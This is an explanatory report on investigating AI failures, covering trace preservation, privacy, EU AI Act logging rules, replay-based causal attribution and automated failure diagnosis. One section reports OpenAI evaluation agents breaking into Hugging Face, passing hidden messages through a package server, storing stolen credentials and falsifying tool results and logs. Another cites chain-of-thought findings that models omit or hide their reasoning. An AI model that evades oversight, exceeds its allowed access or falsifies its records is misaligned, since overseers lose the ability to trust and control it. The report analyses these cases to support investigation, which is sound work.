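According to Anthropic, one of the three bugs behind Claude's poor answers in August 2025 involved operations that should have agreed on the most probable token but ran at different levels of numerical precision. As a result, the best token sometimes dropped out of consideration. When engineers fixed this, they exposed a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had been hiding. It made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before and after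 it and with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

An engineer who had saved the prompt and seed, but not the batch size or compiler version, might have replayed the prompt indefinitely without reproducing that failure. Developers should therefore store the original output in full, because they can't count on regenerating it.

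Investigators can still use replay to test causes if they run it many times and compare failure rates. By the rule of three, they need about 150 replays without a failure to rule out a fault that appears in 2% of runs.

### A model's account of its own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Investigators can also ask a model afterwards why it did something. Both are the model's own accounts, and neither proves why it acted. The later explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it from whatever is in its context at that point and may have no access to the computation that produced the original act.

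Reasoning recorded during the run is more useful than explanations produced later. Ezell and colleagues note that it can contain false assumptions or openly stated plans, and that OpenAI's models had reasoned about cheating on tasks before they did so. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and examined the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

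Given those figures, the absence of a reason from the text is very weak evidence that it didn't influence the model. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that models penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide that reasoning, so investigators should find out whether a developer trained the model in that way. Investigators can use what a model wrote to form a hypothesis, then check it against the model's actions and, better, against what happens when they change the supposed cause.

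### Privacy

Complete traces contain people's private conversations. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy controls, which limit how and when engineers can read those conversations, kept engineers from examining the ones they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. The company said this was particularly true of conversations that users had not reported as feedback. The controls were working as intended, and few people would want a company to drop them whenever its product misbehaves.

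Scheduled deletion can also destroy records an investigation needs. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. On a 30-day schedule, the log of the first misrouted requests of August 5 would have expired on September 4, the day Anthropic deployed its fix. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. Investigators should therefore begin by suspending deletion of the traces they may need. Deciding who can read those traces can wait a little.

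The least intrusive way to read a conversation is to have the user submit it. After its investigation, Anthropic asked users to report bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps. Users consent to sharing these reports, but the sample has the same biases as any set of complaints.

Redaction lets more people see more traces. Ezell and colleagues suggest using redacted logs for incident reports and keeping the complete logs in reserve. But redaction can remove the cause of a failure along with the personal details, for instance if an agent confused two customers with the same surname. Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder preserves some of this information. Someone should still keep the sealed original in case the placeholder hides the fault.

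When investigators need the originals, a developer can give named people access to specified traces until a fixed date, and log what they open. This is slower than giving a whole engineering team access. Ezell and colleagues would also let developers keep logs longer when an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. That seems better than a single retention period, although it means keeping the most sensitive records longest.

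### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A general chatbot or coding agent will usually fall outside that category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), a blog post, groups these events into those relevant to risks and modifications, those the provider needs for monitoring after release, and those that concern day-to-day operation. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For most systems, the Act specifies the purposes of the logs but not their fields, so a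 log could probably satisfy Article 12 without including the full prompt or the batch size.

After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. The wording covers investigations and does not mention emergency measures, so a prompt rollback to protect people looks compatible with it. Whether or not that reading is right, a provider is much safer if it has kept an intact copy of the faulty version.

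A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, as the date for uses in the Act's Annex III. The date for AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028. These dates cover the logging and retention duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have moved with the others.

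### The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an internal evaluation environment, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. The incident shows in unusual detail how investigators pieced together events from records that several organisations held, although it happened during a test and so is not a case of offline tests missing a failure that later appeared in production.

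Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack on the company, which it analysed with its own AI agents. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox and matched them with logs from its own platform. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not yet know which model was behind it.

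OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, its monitoring alerts and the server through which the agents fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on June 27. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

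The server failed late on July 4. The next day responders found signs that agents had compromised it, took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online early on July 6. Preserving the storage before bringing up a replacement is the right order, and it probably explains how OpenAI could later date activity on the old server precisely. The agents' first message there was from May 12, and the first file they wrote was from April 20, three months before OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, so logs kept for only 30 days would not have included either.

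Preserving the storage did not prevent the later intrusion into Hugging Face. The evidence existed, but OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the intrusion took place between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records on July 20. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in files they preserved from an account on a third company's service, where agents had been storing material. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up, it would have lost this link.

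OpenAI then brought in outside reviewers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which three people examined over six days at OpenAI's premises. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the first sets of transcripts, OpenAI supplied a more complete set for their third visit. Some activity was still missing, and the times in their charts are reconstructions that may be slightly off.

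OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 onwards. The earlier activity in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. The review is good evidence of what the agents did in that week, but it can't establish how they came to behave that way. OpenAI searched its training records and found that related behaviour had increased during training, but the outside reviewers did not check that claim.

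The agents had also tried to falsify the records. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in a summary under the same title that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, contained false tool results. All the false results the reviewers saw were small tests and easy to notice. In one, a command that should have paused returned at once, the kind of mismatch that reliable timestamps expose. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the reviewers saw no successful change to it.

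OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements are compatible if the logging system accurately stored results that were already false when they reached it. A cryptographic hash, the usual protection for evidence, would not catch this. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it shows whether anyone has altered a copy since it was preserved, but not whether the record was true when the system wrote it. To check that, investigators need a second record that the agent could not alter, such as the platform logs Hugging Face kept.

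The reviewers relied on the agents' written reasoning to determine why they attacked Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents' conduct supports this. Within hours of making contact with each other, they had worked out how to generate the answers, so they had little reason to steal them.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish one basic record, the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how far the instructions contributed to the attack.

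## What counts as the earliest causal failure

Once the records are safe, investigators can look for the point where the run went wrong. A failed run usually contains several events that someone could call the cause, and each suggests a different repair.

Suppose a shop's ordering agent has to buy 400 units of a product that comes in cartons of ten. At step 2 it misspells the supplier's name, gets an error and tries again with the right spelling. At step 4 it mistakes 400 units for 400 cartons. At step 6 the draft order shows a total of £16,000 instead of the usual £1,600. At step 8 the agent places the order anyway, and 4,000 units arrive the next morning.

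| Term | Meaning | In the ordering run |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The harm or wrong result that people notice | 4,000 units at the door |
| First visible error | The earliest step that looks wrong to someone reading the trace | The misspelled name |
| Earliest warning | The earliest record that could have alerted someone, whether or not it helped cause the failure | The £16,000 total |
| Earliest causal failure | The first step whose correction would have prevented the failure, or made it much less likely | Taking 400 to mean cartons |
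| Contributing condition | A circumstance that made the failure possible or worse | An order tool with no upper limit |
| Root cause | The underlying reason that such failures keep happening | A catalogue that lists some products by unit and others by carton |

Writers use "root cause" inconsistently. *ReCast* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents, uses it for the earliest decisive error in a single run. Engineers often mean an underlying problem, such as the confusing catalogue here. The difference matters because correcting step 4 would have saved this order but left the catalogue just as confusing.

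*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful category, the carrier, a step that passes on an earlier error without adding a new one. Step 8 did the damage, but it is a carrier because the agent correctly placed an order that was already wrong.

### The formal definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that several later papers adopt. They write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the resulting run *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

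*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the target is the one with the smallest *t*.

Someone has to judge that a step was a mistake before applying this test. Otherwise, reasonable choices could count as the earliest causal failure. For example, the order would have been right if the agent had picked a supplier that sells single units, but using the regular supplier was not a mistake.

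The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in almost every run, because a run with no further mistakes will succeed if the task is still possible. The misspelled name would then be the earliest causal failure. In *ReCast*, the same system reruns from the corrected step and can repeat its later errors. That version is more useful because investigators can carry it out and because a repaired system will still be prone to its other errors.

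### When the same system can succeed or fail

An AI system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting point, so a single successful replay proves little. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems, with the temperature at zero. When they reran the whole task, the same failure came back in 67.97% of attempts. When they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the system continue from there, it came back in 80.78%. These figures do not give a success rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed in a new way, but they show that a failure can disappear without a repair.

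The definition for such systems therefore compares two probabilities:

Δₜ = P(success | step *t* corrected) − P(success | step *t* as recorded)

In both cases, investigators restore everything before step *t* and let the same system run freely afterwards. The second term is the unchanged replay. The earliest causal failure is the first mistake for which Δₜ is large.

Suppose investigators replay the ordering run 100 times in each condition. When they replay from step 4, the agent succeeds 8 times with the recorded quantity, because it occasionally notices the strange total, and 95 times with the corrected quantity, so Δ₄ is 87 percentage points. When they replay from step 2, the agent succeeds 43 times with the misspelling and 44 times without it, so Δ₂ is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

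An investigator who skipped the unchanged replay would see that the original run failed and that 44% of runs succeeded after the spelling was fixed, and might conclude that the misspelling caused the failure. Those runs succeeded because the agent reads the quantity again at step 4 and gets it right about 40% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also gives the system another chance at the step that matters.

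Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step at which letting the system decide again still has a statistically clear effect. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) contrasts this rule with picking the earliest such step. Shah's rule finds the last place where a safeguard could have caught the problem, which in the ordering run is probably just before the agent places the order. Picking the earliest step finds where the error entered. Comparing with an unchanged replay avoids the trap while still letting investigators pick the earliest step, because both sets of runs get the same second chance.

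Investigators should choose how large Δₜ must be before they see the results. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts a correction if at least two of three replays succeed and the unchanged run fails the same test. This rule was reasonable for the paper's experiments, which had little randomness, but with the probabilities from step 2 it would accept the useless spelling fix about a quarter of the time.

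A snapshot can also fail to restore "everything before step *t*". Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies had identical fingerprints, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. The copies always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the problem. Once the snapshot included the position, all 24 matched. The experiment used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the final result never changed, so it does not measure how often such errors would mislead an investigation.

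Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish what an agent has been shown from what has happened in the world. If the agent had already saved a draft for 400 cartons in the supplier's system, correcting only the text of step 4 would leave that draft in place. Investigators who want to measure the full effect of an error have to correct what the agent was shown and undo what changed in the world.

### The argument for seeking the earliest step

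The argument is that such a step exists, that people can identify it, and that fixing it will stop the failure from recurring. If all three claims are true, repairing that one early step also removes the later errors it caused.

The evidence that failed runs have such a decisive step is mixed. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 298 failed runs of a coding agent, had a language model diagnose each one, and replayed it with the diagnosed step fixed. A single fix rescued 50.3% of the runs, and up to five fixes rescued 67.1%. A rescue counted only if a second replay also passed. This reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't replace a comparison with unchanged replays, which would show how often the runs pass without a fix. On the other hand, some of the runs that were not rescued may have had a decisive step that the model failed to find.

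People often struggle to agree on which step caused a failure. The experts who labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and the best automatic method found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In 9 of those 14, the system had made several attempts at the task within one run, each with its own possible point of failure, so there may be no single step that explains the outcome.

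A successful replay corrects one run but leaves the system unchanged, so it is not enough to support the claim about recurrence. Developers have to turn the correction into a new prompt, tool or model. A diagnosis can help with future runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned diagnoses of failed runs into written guidance for the agent. Success rose by an average of 10.8% when the agent repeated the same tasks and by a modest 5.7% when it used the guidance on new tasks.

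Four kinds of case put more pressure on the argument.

### Two errors that would each have caused the failure

Suppose the ordering agent also chose the wrong delivery address at step 7. Correcting only the quantity would still send the goods to the wrong address, and correcting only the address would still send ten times too many. If the uncorrected error recurs on every replay, neither error is decisive, so the definition identifies no cause even though the run has two.

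Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) addresses this problem with a formal account of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular outcome. Roughly, an investigator may hold other events fixed, even in ways that did not happen, and then ask whether the outcome depends on the event in question. If the address had been right, the outcome would have depended on the quantity, so the quantity error is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the address error. To avoid making everything a cause, the account also requires that the failure still occur when the investigator restores the original event, and that the cause contain nothing superfluous. Halpern's 2015 revision allows investigators to hold other events fixed only as they actually were, which makes the two errors together the cause, and neither one alone.

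The revised answer is more useful for repairs because it identifies two things to fix. Li and colleagues reach much the same result by looking for every minimal set of corrections that restores success. They write {quantity, address} when developers must fix both, and {quantity} and {address} as separate sets when fixing either is enough. They tried this on 24 arithmetic runs by a small group of agents. Eight of the runs needed two repairs, and replaying one correction at a time found none of those eight. They already had the correct messages to substitute, whereas investigators of a production failure would have to write them.

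The probabilistic definition works better if the second error happens only by chance in some runs. If the agent picks the wrong address in only 30% of runs, correcting the quantity raises the chance of success from almost zero to about 70%. The wrong quantity is then the earliest causal failure, and the wrong address is a separate fault to record. But if the wrong address is stored in the agent's memory and is used in every run, investigators should report the two errors as a pair.

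In either case, preventing a recurrence requires fixing both faults, and the second may stay hidden until someone fixes the first. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a paper on training robots to recover from failures, gives the example of a tool call with an invalid argument name. Correcting the name lets the call run, which reveals that the call used the wrong tool.

### An early error that the agent repaired

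Investigators who read a trace from the top typically find errors like the misspelled supplier. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, more than seven per run, but only one in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331. Another 6.6% went unrepaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted two search results instead of four and never used the number. The rest persisted to the end of the run.

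The first visible error is a poor guess at the cause, because the agent might have repaired it anyway. Such errors are easy to rule out by comparing corrected replays with unchanged ones, since correcting them barely changes the success rate.

An agent can recover from an error and still fail because the recovery took too many steps. If it has 100 steps for a task and uses 60 of them recovering from a wrong turn, it may run out before finishing. Qi and colleagues keep an error on the list of candidates if recovering from it took more than half the run. Replays will show this effect only under the original step limit, so investigators should restore that limit along with everything else.

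Fixing a harmless error won't prevent this failure from recurring. It may still be worth doing, because the agent might not recover next time.

### A check that never happened

If the agent was instructed to confirm the pack size before ordering and didn't, there is no faulty step to correct. The definition still works if a correction can insert a step, but investigators have to decide where to insert it. The sensible place is just before the first action that should have waited for the check.

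When an agent omits a step, readers of its trace tend to notice late. Wang and colleagues inserted faults into successful runs and asked a language model to find them. The model picked the message immediately after the omission in all 169 cases where the agent had stopped too early, and in 75 of 90 where an edit had been deleted. The error is small for a human reader, but the answer is still wrong if the rule requires the exact step.

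A larger difficulty is that many missing checks would have prevented the failure. For example, the shop's owner could have called the supplier, or the supplier could have questioned the order. Investigators should count a missing check as the earliest causal failure only if a rule, a specification or ordinary practice required it. They should list the others as possible improvements.

Adding a missing check can be a better repair than fixing the error it would have caught. An agent that always confirms the pack size will avoid this failure even if it still misreads quantities, and it will also catch other pack-size mistakes.

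### A step that was harmless until something else changed

Now suppose the agent had sent "400" for months without specifying units or cartons, and the supplier's software had always treated the number as units. Then the supplier changed the software to treat it as cartons. The trace of the failed run would look just like the traces of earlier successful runs.

Which step is decisive depends on how far back investigators look. Within the run, it is the step that sent "400" without a unit, if they consider that a mistake. If they include the supplier's changes, it is the software update. The trace does not show the update, so they need the change logs and other records of external state.

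The two answers also differ in how well they prevent recurrence. The shop could ask the supplier to reverse its change, but that would restore service only until the next update. Having the agent state the unit is a fix the shop can make itself, and it would protect against further changes of the same kind.

### The systems-safety objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the starting point of any chain of events is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add earlier events. Drawing on the work of Jens Rasmussen, she observes that investigators often stop for reasons unrelated to causation: they run out of information, or they reach a familiar kind of event, something they know how to fix, or a person whose mistake seems explanation enough. She would rather ask why the controls on the system, including its management and design,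 allowed the accident.

This criticism applies readily to AI investigations. Because a trace has a definite first line, investigators may assume the failure began there. The available records can also limit how far back an investigation goes. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face case, the outside review began at June 26 and could not establish how the agents had come to behave as they did.

Leveson also points out that accidents can happen when every component works as intended. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems, gives an example in which one agent finds valid accommodation for a trip and another finds valid transport, but together they cost more than the traveller's budget. A cheaper hotel or a cheaper train would solve the problem, but neither choice was a mistake. It would be wrong to blame the choice of hotel just because it came first.

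The best reply is to claim only that the earliest causal failure is a point at which a repair would have worked, within a boundary the investigators have stated, such as one run or one company's software changes over six months. Investigators should report it together with the contributing conditions, and say so if they find no such point. For the trip, they would report that nobody was responsible for checking the total. This accepts Leveson's main point that where to start is a choice, but still gives engineers a claim they can test by replay. They usually can't test "the controls were inadequate" that way until someone says which control and what it should have done.

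### Anthropic's compiler bug

The compiler bug behind some of Claude's poor answers in August 2025 went back at least eight months. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. The setting that allowed this conversion was on by default, so the compiler was working as designed.

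In late August 2025 (the company's account gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that selects tokens. The rewrite fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which engineers believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding the separate compiler bug in the approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, so once the workaround was gone, wrong tokens reached users.

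Each definition, and each boundary, picks out a different event:

| What investigators look for | Event | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Users report worse answers | Roll back the affected models |
| Earliest warning | Dropped tokens in December 2024 | Find the cause of an odd result before working around it |
| Earliest causal failure in one response | The approximate method misses the most probable token | Use an exact method |
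| Earliest causal failure in Anthropic's changes from December 2024 | The August rewrite removes the workaround | Restore the workaround |
| Earliest causal failure, including outside software | The defect enters the compiler, on a date Anthropic does not give | Fix the compiler |
| Contributing condition | The fault appears only with certain batch sizes and model configurations | Test more combinations |

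The December workaround delayed the failure, so it fails the test for the earliest causal failure. If engineers had fixed the precision mismatch properly in December and added no workaround, nothing would have hidden the compiler bug, and users might have received wrong tokens eight months sooner. The workaround was still a contributing condition, because it hid the bug and made its own removal look safe.

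Anthropic's decision to use the approximate method doesn't qualify either, although an exact method would have prevented the failure. The approximate method was much faster, and its inaccuracies should have affected only the least probable tokens. The choice was reasonable given what engineers knew, so it was not a mistake under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Anthropic made repairs at several of these points. It rolled back the change on its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4 and on Opus 3 on September 12. That stopped the harm but left the fault in place, where a later rewrite could expose it. The company then switched to an exact method, after finding that it was no longer too slow to use, and began working with the compiler's developers on a fix that would also protect other users.

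Engineers reproduced the compiler fault in a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the fault exists. The evidence that it affected particular models is weaker. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5, but rolled back Opus 3 because users had reported problems compatible with the bug.

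## Finding the earliest causal failure

To find the earliest causal failure, investigators reconstruct what happened, list the steps that could have caused the failure, and replay the run from each step with and without a correction. Suppose an AI agent handles returns for a shop. On Monday the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60. On Tuesday a customer asks to return a kettle bought 45 days earlier, and the agent refuses.

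### Putting the records on one timeline

The trace records only what the agent saw and did, so investigators merge it with the logs of every other system involved, after correcting for differences between clocks.

| Time | Record | Event | As expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Policy database | The 60-day policy replaces the 30-day one | Yes |
| Mon 23:00 | Search index | The nightly update fails, so the old policy still ranks first | No |
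| Tue 10:02:05 | Trace, step 3 | The agent looks for the order under the wrong month | No |
| Tue 10:02:31 | Trace, step 7 | The agent opens the old policy, though the new one is second in the results | No |
| Tue 10:02:58 | Trace, step 12 | The agent records a refusal | No |
| Tue 10:03:10 | Trace, step 14 | The agent emails the refusal to the customer | No |

To fill in the last column, investigators need to know what should have happened at each point. They can get this from the specification, successful runs on similar requests, or someone who knows the job. The first departure from the expected state was on Monday night, before the run began, and the first one in the trace was at step 3. Investigators can start looking at these two points, but either departure could be harmless.

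The candidates are steps 3, 7 and 12, the mistakes from that point on that could have affected the outcome. Step 14 is not a candidate because it only passed on a decision the agent had already made. The index failure is also a candidate. Investigators can test it by repairing the index in a restored copy and replaying the whole run.

A run of several hundred steps may have too many candidates to test. Investigators can narrow the search by restarting the agent at intervals, such as every twentieth step, and letting it choose its actions again without any correction. If it succeeds half the time from step 40 but almost never from step 60, the run probably went wrong between those steps. Shah uses a similar method that makes the agent choose a single step again and measures how much the outcomes change. Shah validated this method only on synthetic cases.

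### Replaying the candidates

For each candidate step, investigators then do the following:

1. Restore the agent's history and the external state to the moment before the step, and check that the restored copy behaves as the original did.
2. Run the unchanged replay, letting the agent continue freely after its original action, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Restore everything again, replace that one action with a correct one, and let the agent continue in the same way.
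4. Repeat both replays enough times to compare their success rates.

Some actions can't be repeated safely. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of irreversible actions that prevent repeated runs. The team has to replace the tools that perform these actions with stand-ins that return what the real tools would have returned. Otherwise, the rerun will differ from the original in more than the one thing the team meant to change.

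The correction can also change too much. If investigators rewrite step 7 so that the agent opens the new policy and notes that the kettle qualifies, they have done part of the agent's later reasoning for it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replay, guards against this by allowing one replacement action and discarding any free-text explanation attached to it.

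Suppose the team runs 40 replays in each condition. To keep the example simple, the unchanged replays succeed equally often from all three steps:

| Replayed from | Unchanged | Corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 2.5 (−12 to 17) |
| Step 7 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 75 (56 to 85) |
| Step 12 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 70 (50 to 81) |

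Correcting step 3 made no detectable difference, but correcting either step 7 or step 12 made a large one. Step 7 is the earliest causal failure because it came before step 12, and the team would choose it even if the two success rates were swapped. Forty replays of each correction are too few to show whether the rates differ. The 95% interval is 71% to 93% for step 7 and 65% to 90% for step 12, and it would take about 900 replays of each to distinguish 85% from 80% reliably.

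Correcting step 12 works because that is where the agent made the wrong decision based on the old policy. Step 12 would be a good place for a safeguard, but an agent that keeps opening the old policy will keep reaching that step with the wrong rule.

Step 7 is the earliest causal failure only among the steps the team tested, so the team could get the wrong answer if it left out a plausible mistake at step 5. Testing many steps can also produce false positives. Of 20 corrections with no real effect, about one will look effective by chance at the usual 5% level, so the team should repeat the most promising comparison with new replays.

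### What goes wrong without unchanged replays

Without unchanged replays, a harmless error can look like the cause, as the misspelled name could in the ordering run. The risk is high if an investigator runs the step 3 correction five times and accepts any success as proof. At a success rate of 12.5%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.875⁵, or 49%. A correction that had no effect would pass this test 41% of the time.

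Canale and Soulis measured how often agents recover without help. They collected 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online retailer. They chose failures that agents rarely avoided when restarted unchanged just before their first irreversible action, where they succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. When the same runs were restarted unchanged from random steps, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, probably because many of those steps came before the decision that led to the failure. Investigators testing a correction therefore also need to replay the run unchanged from the same step, because the success rate at one step may be a poor guide to the rate at another.

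Unchanged replays can also show when a correction does harm. In one of these runs, a model proposed a different refund amount. The agent failed all five replays with that amount but succeeded in three of five with the original. Without the unchanged replays, the correction would have seemed to have no effect. The difference could still be chance, since there were so few replays.

### Bisection for software and configuration faults

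Sometimes the timeline points to a change in the system instead of a step in the run. If there are many versions between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail, investigators can use bisection, which starts by testing the version halfway between. If it fails, they search the earlier half, and if it works, the later half. Six tests are enough for 64 versions, because each test halves the number that remain.

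With an AI system, each test has to be a batch of runs. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, a faulty version will pass a batch of 20 about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰), and the chance of at least one such false pass over six tests could reach 7%. Batches of 30 bring that chance below 1%. Every version must also run with the same inputs and the same external state, or a change in the data may look like a change in the software.

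Bisection assumes that the system went from good to bad once. This assumption failed for Claude Code in the spring of 2026, when three separate changes made it worse at different times. An engineer bisecting between early March and April 18 with a general quality test would have tried a version from late March, found it degraded, and ended at the March 4 change in reasoning effort, missing the other two changes. A separate search for each symptom works better, for example one that tests only whether the agent remembers its reasoning after an idle hour.

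Bisection can also stop at the change that exposed a fault rather than the one that introduced it. A compiler bug caused some of Claude's poor answers in August 2025. Bisecting Anthropic's own versions would have led to the August rewrite, but the defect was in outside software.

If the first bad version contains several changes, investigators have to separate their effects, either by adding the changes one at a time to the good version or by removing them one at a time from the bad one. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, removal would have been better, because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. But it would have been expensive, because undoing a change made during training requires retraining the model.

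### How well language models find the step by reading logs

Testing every step of a 100-step run with 40 replays in each of two conditions would take 8,000 replays. Having a language model read the log and name the likely step takes far less computation. Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well this works. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 are short logs from automatically generated teams of agents, and 58 are longer logs from one hand-built system. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels.

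Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The best result was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. According to a comparison by Liao and colleagues, random guessing finds the step 19.1% of the time in the short logs and 4.2% in the long ones. On the short logs, all three methods did slightly worse than random guessing.

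Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models on the same benchmark by prompting them directly. The best step accuracy was 52.38% on short traces, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.29% on long ones, by Opus 4.8. But the test set was small. The percentages are consistent with 33 correct out of 63 short traces and 11 out of 28 long ones, so the 95% intervals would be about 40–64% and 24–58%. One more correct answer on the long traces would add 3.6 points, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable.

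Some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels. GPT-5 agreed with the labelled step in 53% of the 15 cases that Ma and colleagues considered clear, but in only 7% of the 14 they considered uncertain.

A model can also score well on some benchmarks by always naming the last step as the failure. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that this answer is correct 67–96% of the time on several existing benchmarks. To test the shortcut, they replayed runs after forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of each one. Its corrections raised the agents' success rate by 28.1 points over unchanged replays, compared with 45.2 points when it could choose which step to correct.

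Reading only failed runs can also mislead people. In a set of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks had placed the attack in such responses, so the first figure doesn't show that they are especially dangerous.

### What the models' activations contain

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the internal activations of small open models contain information about the failing step that is missing from the models' answers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to recognise the labelled step. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the best prompt identified the step in 14.29% of short traces, and the probe identified it in 47.62%. On long traces, the figures were 7.14% and 28.57%.

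The gap is large, but the probes learned from labelled steps in the same benchmark, so they may have learned some of its regularities along with real signs of error. Even with that advantage, no probe beat the best large model's ordinary answers. *ReCast* reports that raw activations separate root-cause steps from others only to a limited extent, and trains an encoder to improve the separation.

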